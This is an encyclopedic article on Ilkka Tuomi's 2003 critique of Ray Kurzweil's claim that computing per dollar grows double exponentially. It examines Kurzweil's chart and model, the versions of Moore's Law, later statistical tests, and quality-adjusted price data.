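# Ilkka Tuomi's 2003 critique of Ray Kurzweil's computing-growth forecasts

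## Kurzweil's charts and the origin of Tuomi's paper

"Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change" is a 2003 paper by the Finnish innovation researcher Ilkka Tuomi criticizing the computing forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. Kurzweil had charted a century of calculating machines and concluded that computing power per dollar grows exponentially, that the growth rate is itself rising, and that the trend leads to a period of extremely rapid change, which he calls the singularity. Tuomi disputed both Kurzweil's data and the way he fitted curves to it. The two debated at Stanford University in September 2003, and Kurzweil published a written response the same month.

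### Two kinds of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage in each period, so its doubling time stays the same (for a falling price, the equivalent is the time it takes to halve). In his November 2002 article *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi gives the example of a savings account with a fixed interest rate, where next year's balance depends only on this year's. In double exponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.

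Price-performance is the amount of computing that a fixed sum buys, such as calculations per second per $1,000. If it rises tenfold every decade, the doubling time stays at three years. If it rises tenfold in the first decade, a hundredfold in the second and ten-thousandfold in the third, the doubling time falls from three years to eighteen months and then to nine months.

| Years elapsed | Exponential growth | Double exponential growth |
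|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |

On an ordinary chart, both columns look almost flat until they rise steeply at the end. On a logarithmic chart, every tenfold rise is a step of the same height. The exponential column climbs one step per decade and forms a straight line, while the double exponential column climbs one step, then two, then four, and curves upward. The two are hard to tell apart over a short period or when the data points are widely scattered.

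### The law of accelerating returns

In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil recalls that he gathered data on information technologies during the 1990s and used them to develop a theory he called the law of accelerating returns. He presented it to a wide public in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The book's best-known claim, as summarized in *Understanding the Accelerating Rate of Change* (Perspectives on Business Innovation, 2003), was that computers would overtake the human brain in computational power by 2020. Silicon chips would reach their physical limits at about the same date, but a reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted that this did not trouble Kurzweil, because his law guaranteed that some other technology would take over.

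In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) describes a feedback process in which people use the best methods from one stage of technology to create the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design new ones. He argues that this feedback alone makes progress exponential. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in improving it, and Kurzweil concludes that this extra investment makes the exponential rate itself grow exponentially. He regards biological evolution as an earlier case of the same process.

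Kurzweil's essay explains this with a short mathematical model, in which V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W is the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, like the savings account, which gives ordinary exponential growth. He then adds N, the total spending on computation, which he assumes is independently growing exponentially, and makes the rate at which W grows proportional to N × V. The percentage growth rate of W is then proportional to N, so it also rises exponentially, and W grows double exponentially.

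The last line of Kurzweil's derivation contains an error. He writes the solution as V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), where t is time and Ca to Cd are constants. The two exponents multiply to give a power of t², so the growth rate rises linearly, not exponentially. The error matters little, because his assumptions do lead to a double exponential when solved correctly, and the curve he fits to real machines has that form. The assumption that V is proportional to W matters far more. Kurzweil calls it conservative, arguing that independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But if V rose only with the square root of W, so that each improvement took more knowledge than the last, the same equations would settle into ordinary exponential growth. The model therefore explains how the growth rate could rise, but data are needed to establish whether it has.

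Kurzweil also applies the law to progress in general, whose rate he takes to be doubling every decade. He infers that a century of progress "at today's rate" will take 25 calendar years, and that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of such progress. Both figures follow if each whole decade is assigned the rate reached at its end. Ten years at double today's rate, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to exactly 100 years of progress. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the first figure becomes about 30 years and the second about 15,000. Kurzweil adds that the acceleration is itself increasing, which would bring these results closer to his. The larger difficulty is that "progress" in this sense has no unit, and he turns to computing because he can measure something there.

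His measure is calculations per second per $1,000, which he plotted for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. They belong to five successive technologies:

- electromechanical calculators, beginning with those of the 1890 US census
- machines built from relays, which are electrically operated switches
- vacuum-tube computers, such as the one that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election
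- computers built from separate transistors
- computers built from integrated circuits, or chips, each holding many transistors

Kurzweil conceded that any one technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off. In his account, a new technology takes over each time an old one levels off, so overall growth continues. He expected existing flat chips to level off by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth technology in the sequence. On his logarithmic chart, the machines fell on a line that bent upward, with a doubling time of three years in the early decades, two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and one year by 2001.

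Kurzweil's argument takes several further steps to get from the hardware curve to the singularity. He estimates the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 calculations per second per connection) and uses the chart to find when $1,000 will buy that much computing. He grants that this is "necessary but not sufficient", since a machine also needs the software of intelligence. He expects that software to come chiefly from scanning the brain and copying its design, with scanners that improve under the same law. Machines that reached the human level would soon pass it, because they can copy learned skills to one another in seconds, and they would then design still more capable successors. The singularity is the point at which this progress becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow, though Kurzweil says the growth rate stays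 finite even then.

This argument depends heavily on the doubling time. Kurzweil says that even an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity would shift his dates by only a few years, and he equates a factor of 100 with about six years. That is correct if computing doubles about once a year, since a factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings. If it doubled every four years, the same error would shift the dates by about 27 years.

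### What Moore said

Moore's Law describes the last of Kurzweil's five technologies. It has been stated in so many versions that Tuomi devoted his 2002 article to sorting them out. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote in *Electronics* magazine that the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year since 1959. He meant the chip with the lowest manufacturing cost per component. Moore forecast 65,000 components by 1975, close to the 65,536 that sixteen yearly doublings from a single transistor would give. The trade journalist Dorsch, in *Does Moore's Law Still Hold Up?*, also gives twelve months as Moore's original doubling time.

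In 1975 Moore lowered his forecast for growth in the number of components per chip. He estimated that since 1959 chips had become about 20 times larger and finer dimensions had packed components about 32 times more densely, which together explained a 640-fold increase. He attributed a further factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as better layouts. He thought that cleverness of this sort was nearly used up, so the number of components would double only about every two years by the end of the decade.

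Tuomi found this calculation shaky. The memory chip that Moore used as his latest data point held 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at roughly 32,000 components but calculated as if it had 64,000, a figure close to his old forecast. Intel soon withdrew the chip. Moore had also changed what he was measuring without saying so, from the chip with the cheapest components to the most complex chip that anyone could make.

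Neither statement contains the popular figure of 18 months. "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years," Moore told an interviewer in 2000. By his account, a colleague at Intel arrived at the number by combining the two-year doubling of components with the rise in clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its operations. The figure was therefore an estimate of processor performance, and writers later applied it to transistor counts. Over ten years, a quantity grows by a factor of 1,024 if it doubles every year, about 100 if it doubles every 18 months, and 32 if it doubles every two years.

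Tuomi also traced how writers extended Moore's Law from components to the processing power of a chip, then to the power of whole computers, and finally to the price of computing, usually keeping the 18-month doubling period. He pointed out that each version is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. Kurzweil's measure, price-performance, belongs with the last of these versions, but he chose it openly. He thinks it is the best measure because it captures advances in computer design as well as smaller transistors. His version of Moore's Law uses the correct doubling period of 24 months, but he adds that the smaller circuits also run twice as fast, which makes a fourfold gain in two years, or a doubling every year.

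### Tuomi and the exchange of 2003

Tuomi worked at the Nokia Research Center from 1987 to 2001, finishing as Principal Scientist for information society and knowledge management. Near the end of that period he was also a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, where he studied innovation networks with the sociologist Manuel Castells, according to Inforte's biography of Tuomi. In 2002 he joined the Institute for Prospective Technological Studies in Seville, part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. He later founded a research company, Meaning Processing Ltd. The Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study (STIAS) lists publications by him on the theory of foresight from 2018 and 2019.

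*The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* appeared in the online journal *First Monday* in November 2002. Tuomi wrote that Moore's Law was not about to end, because it "never was valid", and argued that the industry's rapid but irregular growth reflected unusual economic conditions. He accepted that exponential growth does occur, but thought that it was rare outside bank accounts and that it "usually ends when it starts to matter."

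The article drew attention well beyond its journal. A submission to the technology news site Slashdot, *Moore's Law Disputed* (2003), announced that Tuomi had proved that Moore's law does not apply. It drew about 250 comments, though the editor remarked that the law had so far outlasted the people predicting its death. The columnist Tweney, in *Does Moore’s Law still hold true?*, took up Tuomi's more practical point that organisations overspend on technology and underestimate the work of changing how people use it. Among historians of the industry, Mollick (2006) later found that the law's glowing reputation did not match its actual performance.

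The article does not cite Kurzweil, and his thesis could be true even if the article is right. If Moore's Law describes only one technology out of five, irregular transistor counts on Intel's chips do not necessarily refute a trend that began in 1890. A critic of the law of accelerating returns had to address the century-long chart itself, as Tuomi did in the 2003 paper.

Kurzweil and Tuomi debated at the Accelerating Change Conference, held at Stanford from 12 to 14 September 2003. Emerson (2003) announced the conference in *The World's First Singularity Conference*, which listed an evaluation of Kurzweil's law among the topics and billed Tuomi as the author of the *First Monday* article. According to the organisers' press release, which Nanotechnology Now reprinted as *Technological Acceleration*, Kurzweil was to present his law and then defend it, first against the biologist Michael Denton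 and then against Tuomi. The release said that Tuomi objected to bad data and offered a rival explanation, that chips had advanced because users found new social uses for them faster than engineers could improve the technology. Kurzweil was due to appear from Boston by three-dimensional telepresence. The equipment failed, but the three men still held their debate that morning, and much of it was about one another's graphs.

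Kurzweil responded in writing later in September, and Tuomi replied. The 2003 paper was never published in a journal; Tuomi posted it on his own web pages as a working paper. Kurzweil's response preserves passages from it, but these need care because Kurzweil, an opponent, selected them, and because he answers the 2002 article and the 2003 paper together, so a quoted sentence may come from either.

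Tuomi argues in his 2003 paper that the history of computing does not show the regular exponential growth that Kurzweil finds in it, let alone a growth rate that is itself rising exponentially. Without that regularity, Kurzweil has no sound basis for extending the fitted curve beyond the data to a singularity.

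## The century-long chart of computing per dollar

Kurzweil's chart plots 49 machines by year and by calculations per second per $1,000, in constant dollars. The vertical axis is logarithmic, and the machines fall on what Kurzweil called "another exponential curve" rather than on a straight line.

Computing became vastly cheaper over the century whether or not the chart bends upward, but the bend matters because Kurzweil's forecasts extend it. Ordinary exponential growth is easy to mistake for acceleration. Kurzweil remarks that it took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second per $1,000, and that by 2001 the industry was adding that much every day. Growth with a constant doubling time would eventually produce the same contrast, since each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones together. Evidence for the double exponential would have to show that the doubling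 time was shrinking.

### The curve and the equations behind it

Kurzweil published the formula for his curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. With S standing for calculations per second per $1,000, it comes to:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000. The curve bends because the factor of 3.4 raises the growth rate 3.4-fold in a century, which halves the doubling time about every 57 years.

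The formula agrees with the first two of Kurzweil's stated doubling times but not quite with the last.

| Period | Doubling time Kurzweil states | Average on his fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 years | 2.8 years |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years | 2.0 years |
| 1966–2000 | 1 year by the end | 1.5 years |

The curve's doubling time is still 1.2 years in 2000 and does not reach one year until about 2015. The "3-2-1" summary therefore makes the acceleration sound sharper than it is in Kurzweil's fitted curve.

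The appendix also restates his feedback model, in which V is computing power per unit of cost, W is knowledge of how to build computers, N is the resources that people devote to computation, and c1 to c4 are constants:

- V = c1 × W
- N = c3 × e^(c4 × t)
- dW/dt = c2 × N × V

Together they make W grow at a percentage rate of c1 × c2 × N. Kurzweil's solution is now a true double exponential, without the error in his 2001 essay.

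The model does not fit the curve, however. In the equations, the growth rate of computing per dollar is proportional to N, the yearly resources for computation. On the curve, that growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, so N would also have risen only 3.4-fold, or about 1.2 percent a year. At that rate, Kurzweil's estimate of about $1 trillion for 2005 implies that the world spent nearly $300 billion on computation in 1900, when the most advanced equipment was the census tabulator. Actual spending must have grown far faster, and the model would then predict a much sharper bend than Kurzweil found. The equations match his data only if some form of diminishing returns is added.

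The result in the appendix also depends heavily on the exact form of the feedback. Knowledge rises exponentially if its growth rate is proportional to its current level, but it becomes infinite at a finite date if the rate is proportional to any higher power of that level, such as its square. Kurzweil rejects that outcome because matter and energy appear to be finite, and because he thinks the trends match a double exponential. He derives the double exponential a second way by adding a term, W × ln W, which he explains as a network effect in which each user gains in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size. (His printed solution is too large by a constant factor of about 2.7, which does not affect its shape.) He chose this term partly because it reproduces the trend, so it is not independent evidence for the trend, and the case for acceleration rests on the data about the machines.

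### The disputed machines

In his 2003 paper, Tuomi challenged several of the data points in Kurzweil's chart, including the one for the IBM 7090, a transistor mainframe introduced in 1959. Kurzweil priced it at $3 million, while the historian Paul Ceruzzi gives $1.6 million to about $2 million. If Ceruzzi is right, the machine delivered between 1.5 and 1.9 times as much computing per dollar as the chart shows.

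That error is large for a price but small on this chart. It moves the point up by between 0.18 and 0.27 orders of magnitude, on an axis that covers more than fourteen, and growth at the rate of the time would make up the difference in less than two years. It also has little effect on the bend. In a rough test, raising the whole middle of the fitted curve by 0.27 orders of magnitude shortens the average doubling time for 1900 to 1950 from 3.0 years to 2.8, and barely changes the 1.6 years for 1950 to 2000. The 7090 is one machine among 49, so its real effect is smaller still.

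Tuomi's objection to the chart's data point for Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine is more serious. The Computer History Museum's *A Brief History* dates Babbage's idea for this general-purpose programmable machine to 1834. He never completed it, so its speed and cost are estimates. Tuomi also found that Kurzweil had shifted its date by about half a century.

A point at the end of a line affects its shape more than one in the middle, and the chart has few other early machines. Suppose a machine at the curve's starting value belongs in 1850 instead of 1900. The same gain up to 1950 then takes a hundred years instead of fifty, and the average doubling time for the early period rises from three years to six. Correcting the date therefore makes the bend sharper, which is a problem for Tuomi if he wants to deny any acceleration. It is also a problem for Kurzweil, because his smooth curve would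 be replaced by a long, nearly flat stretch and then a sudden climb.

Tuomi also pointed out that early machines rarely ran at their theoretical speeds. Relays stuck, vacuum tubes burned out, and operators needed time to set up each problem. This affects the shape of the chart only if the gap between theoretical and useful speed changed over time. If every machine achieved a tenth of its rated speed, all the points would move down together and the bend would stay the same. If only the earliest machines fell so far short, true growth in the early decades was faster than the chart shows, and the bend is partly an artifact. Modern processors also spend much of their time waiting for data, so correcting for useful speed could lower the growth estimate as well as raise it.

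Kurzweil replied that the trend holds without the disputed points. He is clearly right about the overall rise, because no plausible correction to a handful of machines could cancel a gain of more than a hundred trillion times. But the double exponential is a claim about the trend's curvature, which depends on a few early machines whose prices, dates and working speeds are the least certain on the chart. Removing some of them does not make the rest more reliable, so better data on the early period would be a stronger reply.

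### What counts as computing power

Computing power has no single measure, a problem Tuomi raised that even perfect records would not solve. An adding machine adds, but a modern processor also stores programs, moves data and does arithmetic on very long numbers, and its speed varies with the task. Anyone plotting both on one axis has to decide how many additions each of these other operations is worth.

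The economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* found that performance had improved since the days of manual computing by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. The higher figure is 45 times the lower one. Over the twentieth century, the two figures amount to growth of about 33 and 38 percent a year. Tuomi's objection is correct, but over a hundred years the choice of standard changes the average growth rate only modestly. It matters more over a decade or two, when a change of standard could easily look like a change in the growth rate.

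The choice also affects whether growth seems to accelerate. The newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity* cites estimates that humanity's total computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. The doubling time fell from about sixteen months to twelve, which is consistent with accelerating returns. But total capacity also rises when people buy more computers, so its growth could accelerate even if computing per dollar grew at a steady rate.

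Tuomi extended the point to change in general, arguing that whether it accelerates depends on which changes one counts. Kurzweil's broader case is open to this objection. His 2001 essay lists events at shrinking intervals, from the first cells, which took billions of years, through the Cambrian explosion and the appearance of humans to fire, the wheel and the World Wide Web. Anyone who compiles such a list today knows recent events in more detail than distant ones, and will tend to put the later entries closer together. The list also treats an invention and a new form of life as the same kind of step. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar complaint in the Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, writing that these histories blend varied phenomena "into categories without differentiation". The computing chart is less vulnerable because it uses a single unit and researchers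 have been able to check it against other data.

### A smooth curve or a sudden break

Nordhaus's work is the most direct check because it covers a century and a half and measures performance instead of counting components. In an early draft, *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) estimated that efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War. Growth then picked up abruptly and averaged 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, a doubling time of about nineteen months. The final version of the study keeps the "major break in the trend around World War II".

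Kurzweil's and Nordhaus's estimates nearly agree after 1940. Kurzweil's curve has an average doubling time of 1.7 years between 1940 and 2001, against Nordhaus's 1.6. But Kurzweil's curve rises about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, while Nordhaus has roughly a tenfold gain over a period more than twice as long. This early difference explains most of the gap between their totals. In a revised draft of *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2002) put the improvement since 1900 at 1 to 5 trillion times, while Kurzweil's curve gives about 250 trillion by 2000.

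Nordhaus therefore supports Tuomi on the point that matters most for forecasting, because his series accelerates only once, in the 1940s. Two straight lines that meet there will look like a single upward curve if the points are scattered enough. But the forecasts differ, because the curve keeps getting steeper after 2000 while the second line continues at 55 percent a year.

The blog post *moores law over 125 years* (2023) finds no such break in the long trend, and reports that neither the world wars nor the Great Depression made a meaningful difference to it. The post shares Kurzweil's view that new technologies take over from old ones as each levels off, but describes the combined result as "a pure exponential" rather than the double exponential he sees.

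Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, ran a formal statistical test of the question. They used Koh and Magee's historical database, which covers storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of these six series go back to the nineteenth century. The team kept only the machines that set a record when they appeared, which left less room to pick convenient examples.

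Their main model has a shape parameter, estimated from the data, that determines whether growth is slower than exponential, exactly exponential or faster. In the last case, the doubling time falls linearly to zero. The model also accounts for the tendency of neighboring points to miss the trend in the same direction. Simpler fits ignore this tendency, which can make a pattern look more certain than it is. In all six series, growth was faster than exponential by a statistically significant margin.

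This is a real difficulty for any reading of Tuomi on which the acceleration is merely a product of Kurzweil's bad data. It does much less for the double exponential. Nagy and colleagues fitted four kinds of trend to each series:

- a simple exponential
- two exponentials joined at a break, as in Nordhaus's account
- Kurzweil's double exponential
- a hyperbolic curve, which becomes infinite at a finite date

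Nagy and colleagues compared the fits with a score that penalizes extra parameters. The broken exponential beat the hyperbolic curve in five of the six series, and Kurzweil's double exponential did worse than the hyperbolic curve in four. They described Kurzweil's form as third "in a very close race" and considered the differences too small to choose among the three. They could confidently reject only the simple exponential. The dates at which the hyperbolic curves became infinite were too uncertain to mean much.

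The authors did not favor the broken exponential for forecasting, despite its good scores, because they reasoned that a trend that has broken once may break again. They also quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that one can tell "any choice of stories from the selection of segments", though they guarded against this by using the fitting procedure to place the break.

Keeping only record-setting machines does not resolve Tuomi's concern about data quality. A machine with an overstated figure counts as a record and keeps real advances out of the data until one beats that figure. Nagy and colleagues had to exclude one such entry, a server from 2001 whose figures turned out to be wrong. Still, errors would have to run in the same direction across storage, bandwidth and calculation to produce the pattern they found.

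### The trend after 2000

Curves that fit the twentieth-century data equally well soon diverge in the twenty-first century, so later prices test them better than refitting the old data does. Kurzweil's formula gives about 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 for 2023, the level he equates with a human brain. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil's own later data fell two orders of magnitude short, which would be about 10^14.

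That is a gain of roughly 40,000 times in 23 years from the curve's value for 2000, while the double exponential required more than 4 million times. The implied doubling time is about 1.5 years, the same as the curve's average for 1966 to 2000. Extending Nordhaus's growth rate of 55 percent a year from the same starting point gives about 6 × 10^13 for 2023, which is off by less than a factor of two. Both the starting value and the shortfall are rounded, so the close match is partly luck. But rounding cannot explain the double exponential's hundredfold error, which suggests that the doubling time stopped shrinking decades ago.

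In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, the economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) tracked the cost of computation, accounting for new types of chip and for cloud computing, in which users rent time on remote machines. They found that the cost kept falling rapidly, in line with its long-run trend, but that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s. This slowdown fits Tuomi's picture of irregular growth better than Kurzweil's, in which the decline should have sped up. It also supports Nagy and colleagues' suspicion that the trend would break again.

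Kurzweil's chart also leaves out gains from better software. His appendix lists the fast Fourier transform, a mathematical shortcut used in analyzing signals, among the innovations that raise computing power. The shortcut gets the same answer with fewer calculations but does not increase how many a machine can perform per second, so it cannot show up on the chart.

A supporter of Kurzweil could reasonably argue that the chart understates progress because people buy computers for results, not calculations. That supporter would be accepting Tuomi's point that computing power has no single measure, and would need a separate data series, measured in results, to show that the growth rate is rising.

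## Chip, price and industry statistics

Tuomi's 2002 article covers a shorter period than Kurzweil's chart but draws on much better records. Intel published the transistor counts of its processors, and economists had been adjusting computer prices for changes in quality since the 1960s. If computing grew at a regular rate, that rate should be visible in these figures.

### Transistors on Intel's processors

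Tuomi began with the processors that Intel listed on its web page about Moore's Law, from the 4004 of 1971, with 2,250 transistors, to the Pentium 4 of 2000, with 42 million. He fitted an exponential curve to them and measured how far each chip lay from it. The Pentium II of 1997 was about 5 million transistors below the curve, which he put at 70 percent, and the Pentium 4 was 7.5 million above it, or 18 percent.

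Those percentages are relative to the actual counts. The Pentium II had 7.5 million transistors, or 60 percent of the curve's value of about 12.5 million. Since the curve doubles about every two years, the chip lagged it by roughly 18 months. An error that serious for planning next year's products is small in a forecast several decades ahead.

The same list contradicts the popular version of Moore's Law, in which transistor counts double every 18 months. At that rate, starting from the 4004, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than it did. Doubling every two years, the rate Moore gave in 1975, overshoots by only about 10 million. Moore's 1975 rate therefore fits the list fairly well, although the article that tests it says the law was never valid.

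Tuomi's stronger evidence comes from a list of all Intel's processors up to the Pentium III and Celeron. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and every 54 months within the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Kurzweil answered that Tuomi had included weaker chips, which Intel made for cheaper machines. He measured from the 8080 of 1974 to the Pentium 4 and found a doubling time of 24 months. His endpoints support this, since growth from 4,500 transistors to 42 million in 26 years is a doubling every 23.7 months.

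Kurzweil's complaint is largely fair, because Moore's 1975 statement concerned the most complex chips. For leading chips alone, the transistor counts in A. E. Brenner's 2001 Physics Today letter, *More on Moore's Law*, rise from about 29,000 in 1980 to 1.2 million in 1990, a doubling every 22 months. Tuomi's 54-month figure also depends on where the period ends. Between the Pentium II and the Pentium 4, the count doubled in less than 18 months.

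But much of that late surge came from Intel moving the cache, a small, fast memory, onto the processor itself. In the Pentium II, part of the cache had been on separate chips in the same package. Tuomi gives the example of the Celeron, which had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998 and 19 million in a new version a couple of months later. The added transistors were memory, which engineers can pack much more densely than the circuits that calculate.

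The measured growth rate also depends on the date assigned to each chip. Tuomi points out that 16-kilobit memory chips could be dated to 1976, when they became available, or perhaps to 1983, when manufacturers shipped the most. His own figures have the same weakness. He describes a rise from 275,000 transistors on 80386 chips in 1988 to 1.4 million at the end of 1992, which is a doubling roughly every two years. But Intel introduced the first 80386 in 1985, and counting from that date gives a doubling time of about three years.

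### What a good fit can show

Kurzweil also reported that a straight line fitted his logarithmic chart of transistor counts with an R² of 0.9873. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. Nearly all the variation here is the overall rise of more than 9,000-fold, so almost any steadily climbing series would have a high R².

Suppose the doubling time had been exactly 20 months for the first thirteen years and exactly 30 months for the next thirteen. The average would be 24 months, and a single straight line through the whole period would have an R² of 0.990, slightly better than Kurzweil's, even though growth slowed by a third halfway through. Kurzweil's R² is also consistent with misses like those Tuomi found. If the chips are spread evenly over the period, it implies a typical error of about 35 percent in the transistor count, or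 ten months in time.

It is in any case odd for Kurzweil to defend a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If transistor counts doubled every 24 months throughout, their growth rate was constant, and the acceleration he claims has to come from something else.

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, identified six waves of growth in the number of transistors per unit of area from 1959 to 2013. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years, then hardly changed for at least three. Forecasts based on a period of rapid growth would therefore have been too high, and those based on a pause too low. A straight trend line hides these waves because they average out over half a century. This is why Tuomi and Kurzweil could each see similar chips as confirming his view.

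Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, attribute much of the disagreement to the word "exponential". Tuomi used it strictly, for growth at a constant percentage rate, while Kurzweil used it loosely, for growth that keeps multiplying even if the rate varies. Muehlhauser and Rieber quote Kurzweil's reply that if Tuomi were right, two computers he had used could never have existed: a machine at MIT in 1967 that ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars, and a recent purchase that ran a billion instructions per second and cost $2,000. Kurzweil accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology is "flat (i.e., linear)".

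Tuomi had not claimed this. If "several million" means between $2 million and $8 million, Kurzweil's two machines imply that computing per dollar doubled every 18 to 20 months on average. But two data points cannot show whether the rate was constant in between.

Nagy and colleagues' tests rejected the strict sense for all six of their long-term series. Tuomi was therefore right about the strict claim, but this weakens Kurzweil's forecasts less than Tuomi supposed, because a forecaster can still work with an uneven rate if the long-run average is stable. The loose sense allows any change of rate, so a trend that meets only that sense cannot be used to predict the dates that Kurzweil's argument depends on.

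### Prices corrected for quality

The median price of a desktop computer in the United States roughly doubled between 1976 and 1990, then fell to about its 1978 level by 1999. Taken literally, those figures mean computers became no cheaper in two decades. Economists therefore calculate quality-adjusted prices, which fall when a machine improves but sells for the same amount.

Tuomi describes two ways to adjust computer prices for changes in quality. A matched-model index follows the price of one configuration from year to year. A hedonic index compares many machines to estimate what each feature is worth. If a 100 MHz computer costs $500 more than a 60 MHz one, and next year's 100 MHz computer costs what the 60 MHz one costs now, the improvement is worth $500.

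Hedonic and matched-model price indexes can differ widely. For computer processors between 1972 and 1984, one study in Tuomi's survey found that prices fell by 19.2 percent a year on a hedonic index and by 8.5 percent on a matched-model index. Prices halve in a little over three years at the faster rate and nearly eight at the slower one. A matched-model index can miss gains that arrive with a new model, because that model has no earlier price for comparison.

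Tuomi made an arithmetical error when he turned these yearly falls into halving times, and it runs through both his 2002 article and the 2003 exchange. A price that falls by a fraction r each year is multiplied by 1 − r, so the number of years it takes to halve is:

T = ln 2 / −ln(1 − r)

If a price falls 32 percent a year, it halves in ln 2 / −ln(0.68) = 1.8 years, or about 22 months. Tuomi gave 30 months. He doesn't show his formula, but all his figures match ln 2 / ln(1 + r), which gives the doubling time of something that grows by r a year. The two formulas differ because a 32 percent price fall lets a dollar buy 47 percent more, not 32 percent more. The mistake is easiest to see with a 50 percent annual fall, which halves the price in one year, while Tuomi's apparent formula gives 1.7 years.

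The same correction changes his range for falls of 30 and 18 percent from 2.6 to 4.2 years to 1.9 to 3.5 years. A speaker at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) made the conversion correctly, matching a three-year doubling of components with a price fall of 21 percent a year and a two-year doubling with 29 percent.

The table corrects the 2002 article's halving times for personal computers. The desktop figures come from a study by the economist Ernst Berndt and two colleagues, and the last row comes from work by the economist Ariel Pakes.

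| Quality-adjusted price | Yearly fall | Halving time in Tuomi's article | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computers, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktop computers, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Desktop computers, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Personal computers, 1995–2000 (Pakes) | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

Tuomi asked whether the price of computing had really halved every 18 months, which requires a fall of 37 percent a year. The evidence available around 1990 still supports his answer that it had not. Most of the studies he cites found falls of 20 to 30 percent a year, and the corrected halving times of 37 to 23 months are still too slow. For the late 1990s, whether his answer holds depends on which estimate one accepts. Berndt's desktop prices halved in less than 18 months, while Pakes's took two and a half times as long.

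The error also hides some acceleration, because it is larger when prices fall faster. After correction, Berndt's halving times shrink from 42 months to 16, as Kurzweil would expect. The decline in memory chip prices slowed instead. On an index Tuomi cites, they fell by 41 percent a year in the late 1970s, 37 percent in the early 1980s and only about 19 percent between 1986 and 1996. Microprocessor prices fell by an average of 35 percent a year from 1985 to 1996, but by 12 percent in 1988 and 66 percent in 1995. A price takes more than five years to halve at the 1988 rate and about eight months at the 1995 rate. Tuomi's argument that prices fell irregularly holds even when every halving time is corrected.

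Quality-adjusted prices can also understate progress. Tuomi notes that they reflect improvements in known features but not the value of a new use, such as connecting a computer to the internet. They can overstate progress too, because heavier software uses up some of the extra speed before the user benefits.

### Money and new markets

In the 2003 exchange, Tuomi argued that accelerating returns would require accelerating resources, and that the chip industry's sales showed no such acceleration. Chip sales had grown by an average of 18 percent a year, and the industry was outgrowing the whole economy by a smaller margin than before. Kurzweil replied that growth of 18 percent a year is exponential.

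Both statements are true, because Tuomi was talking about a rising growth rate and Kurzweil about a steady one. In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate of computing rises in step with spending, so the theory requires only steady growth in spending, not the rising rate Tuomi asked for.

The 18 percent annual growth in sales also shows how far that model overshoots. Over forty years, that growth multiplies sales about 750-fold. If the growth rate of computing had risen by the same factor, a doubling time of three years would have shrunk to a day and a half, but transistor counts on leading chips kept doubling about every two years. Sales are only a rough substitute for spending on better technology, but Tuomi notes that the cost of a new chip factory also grew roughly exponentially, reaching $2 billion by 2002. Most of the extra money seems to have gone into keeping the doubling rate steady.

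An industry that grows by 18 percent a year while the economy grows by 5 percent doubles its share of the economy about every six years. If it started at 2 percent, it would make up the whole economy in about 34 years. Its growth has to slow before then, and in 2002 Tuomi thought that computing was already large enough for the slowdown to begin.

Bajikar (2022), in *Battle of Exponentials*, a post for the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, reports that sales growth has recently accelerated, partly because the cost of a transistor is no longer falling as fast. If buyers want ever more chips and each chip gets cheaper more slowly, revenue rises. Revenue therefore grew while improvement slowed, whereas Kurzweil's model links more money to faster improvement.

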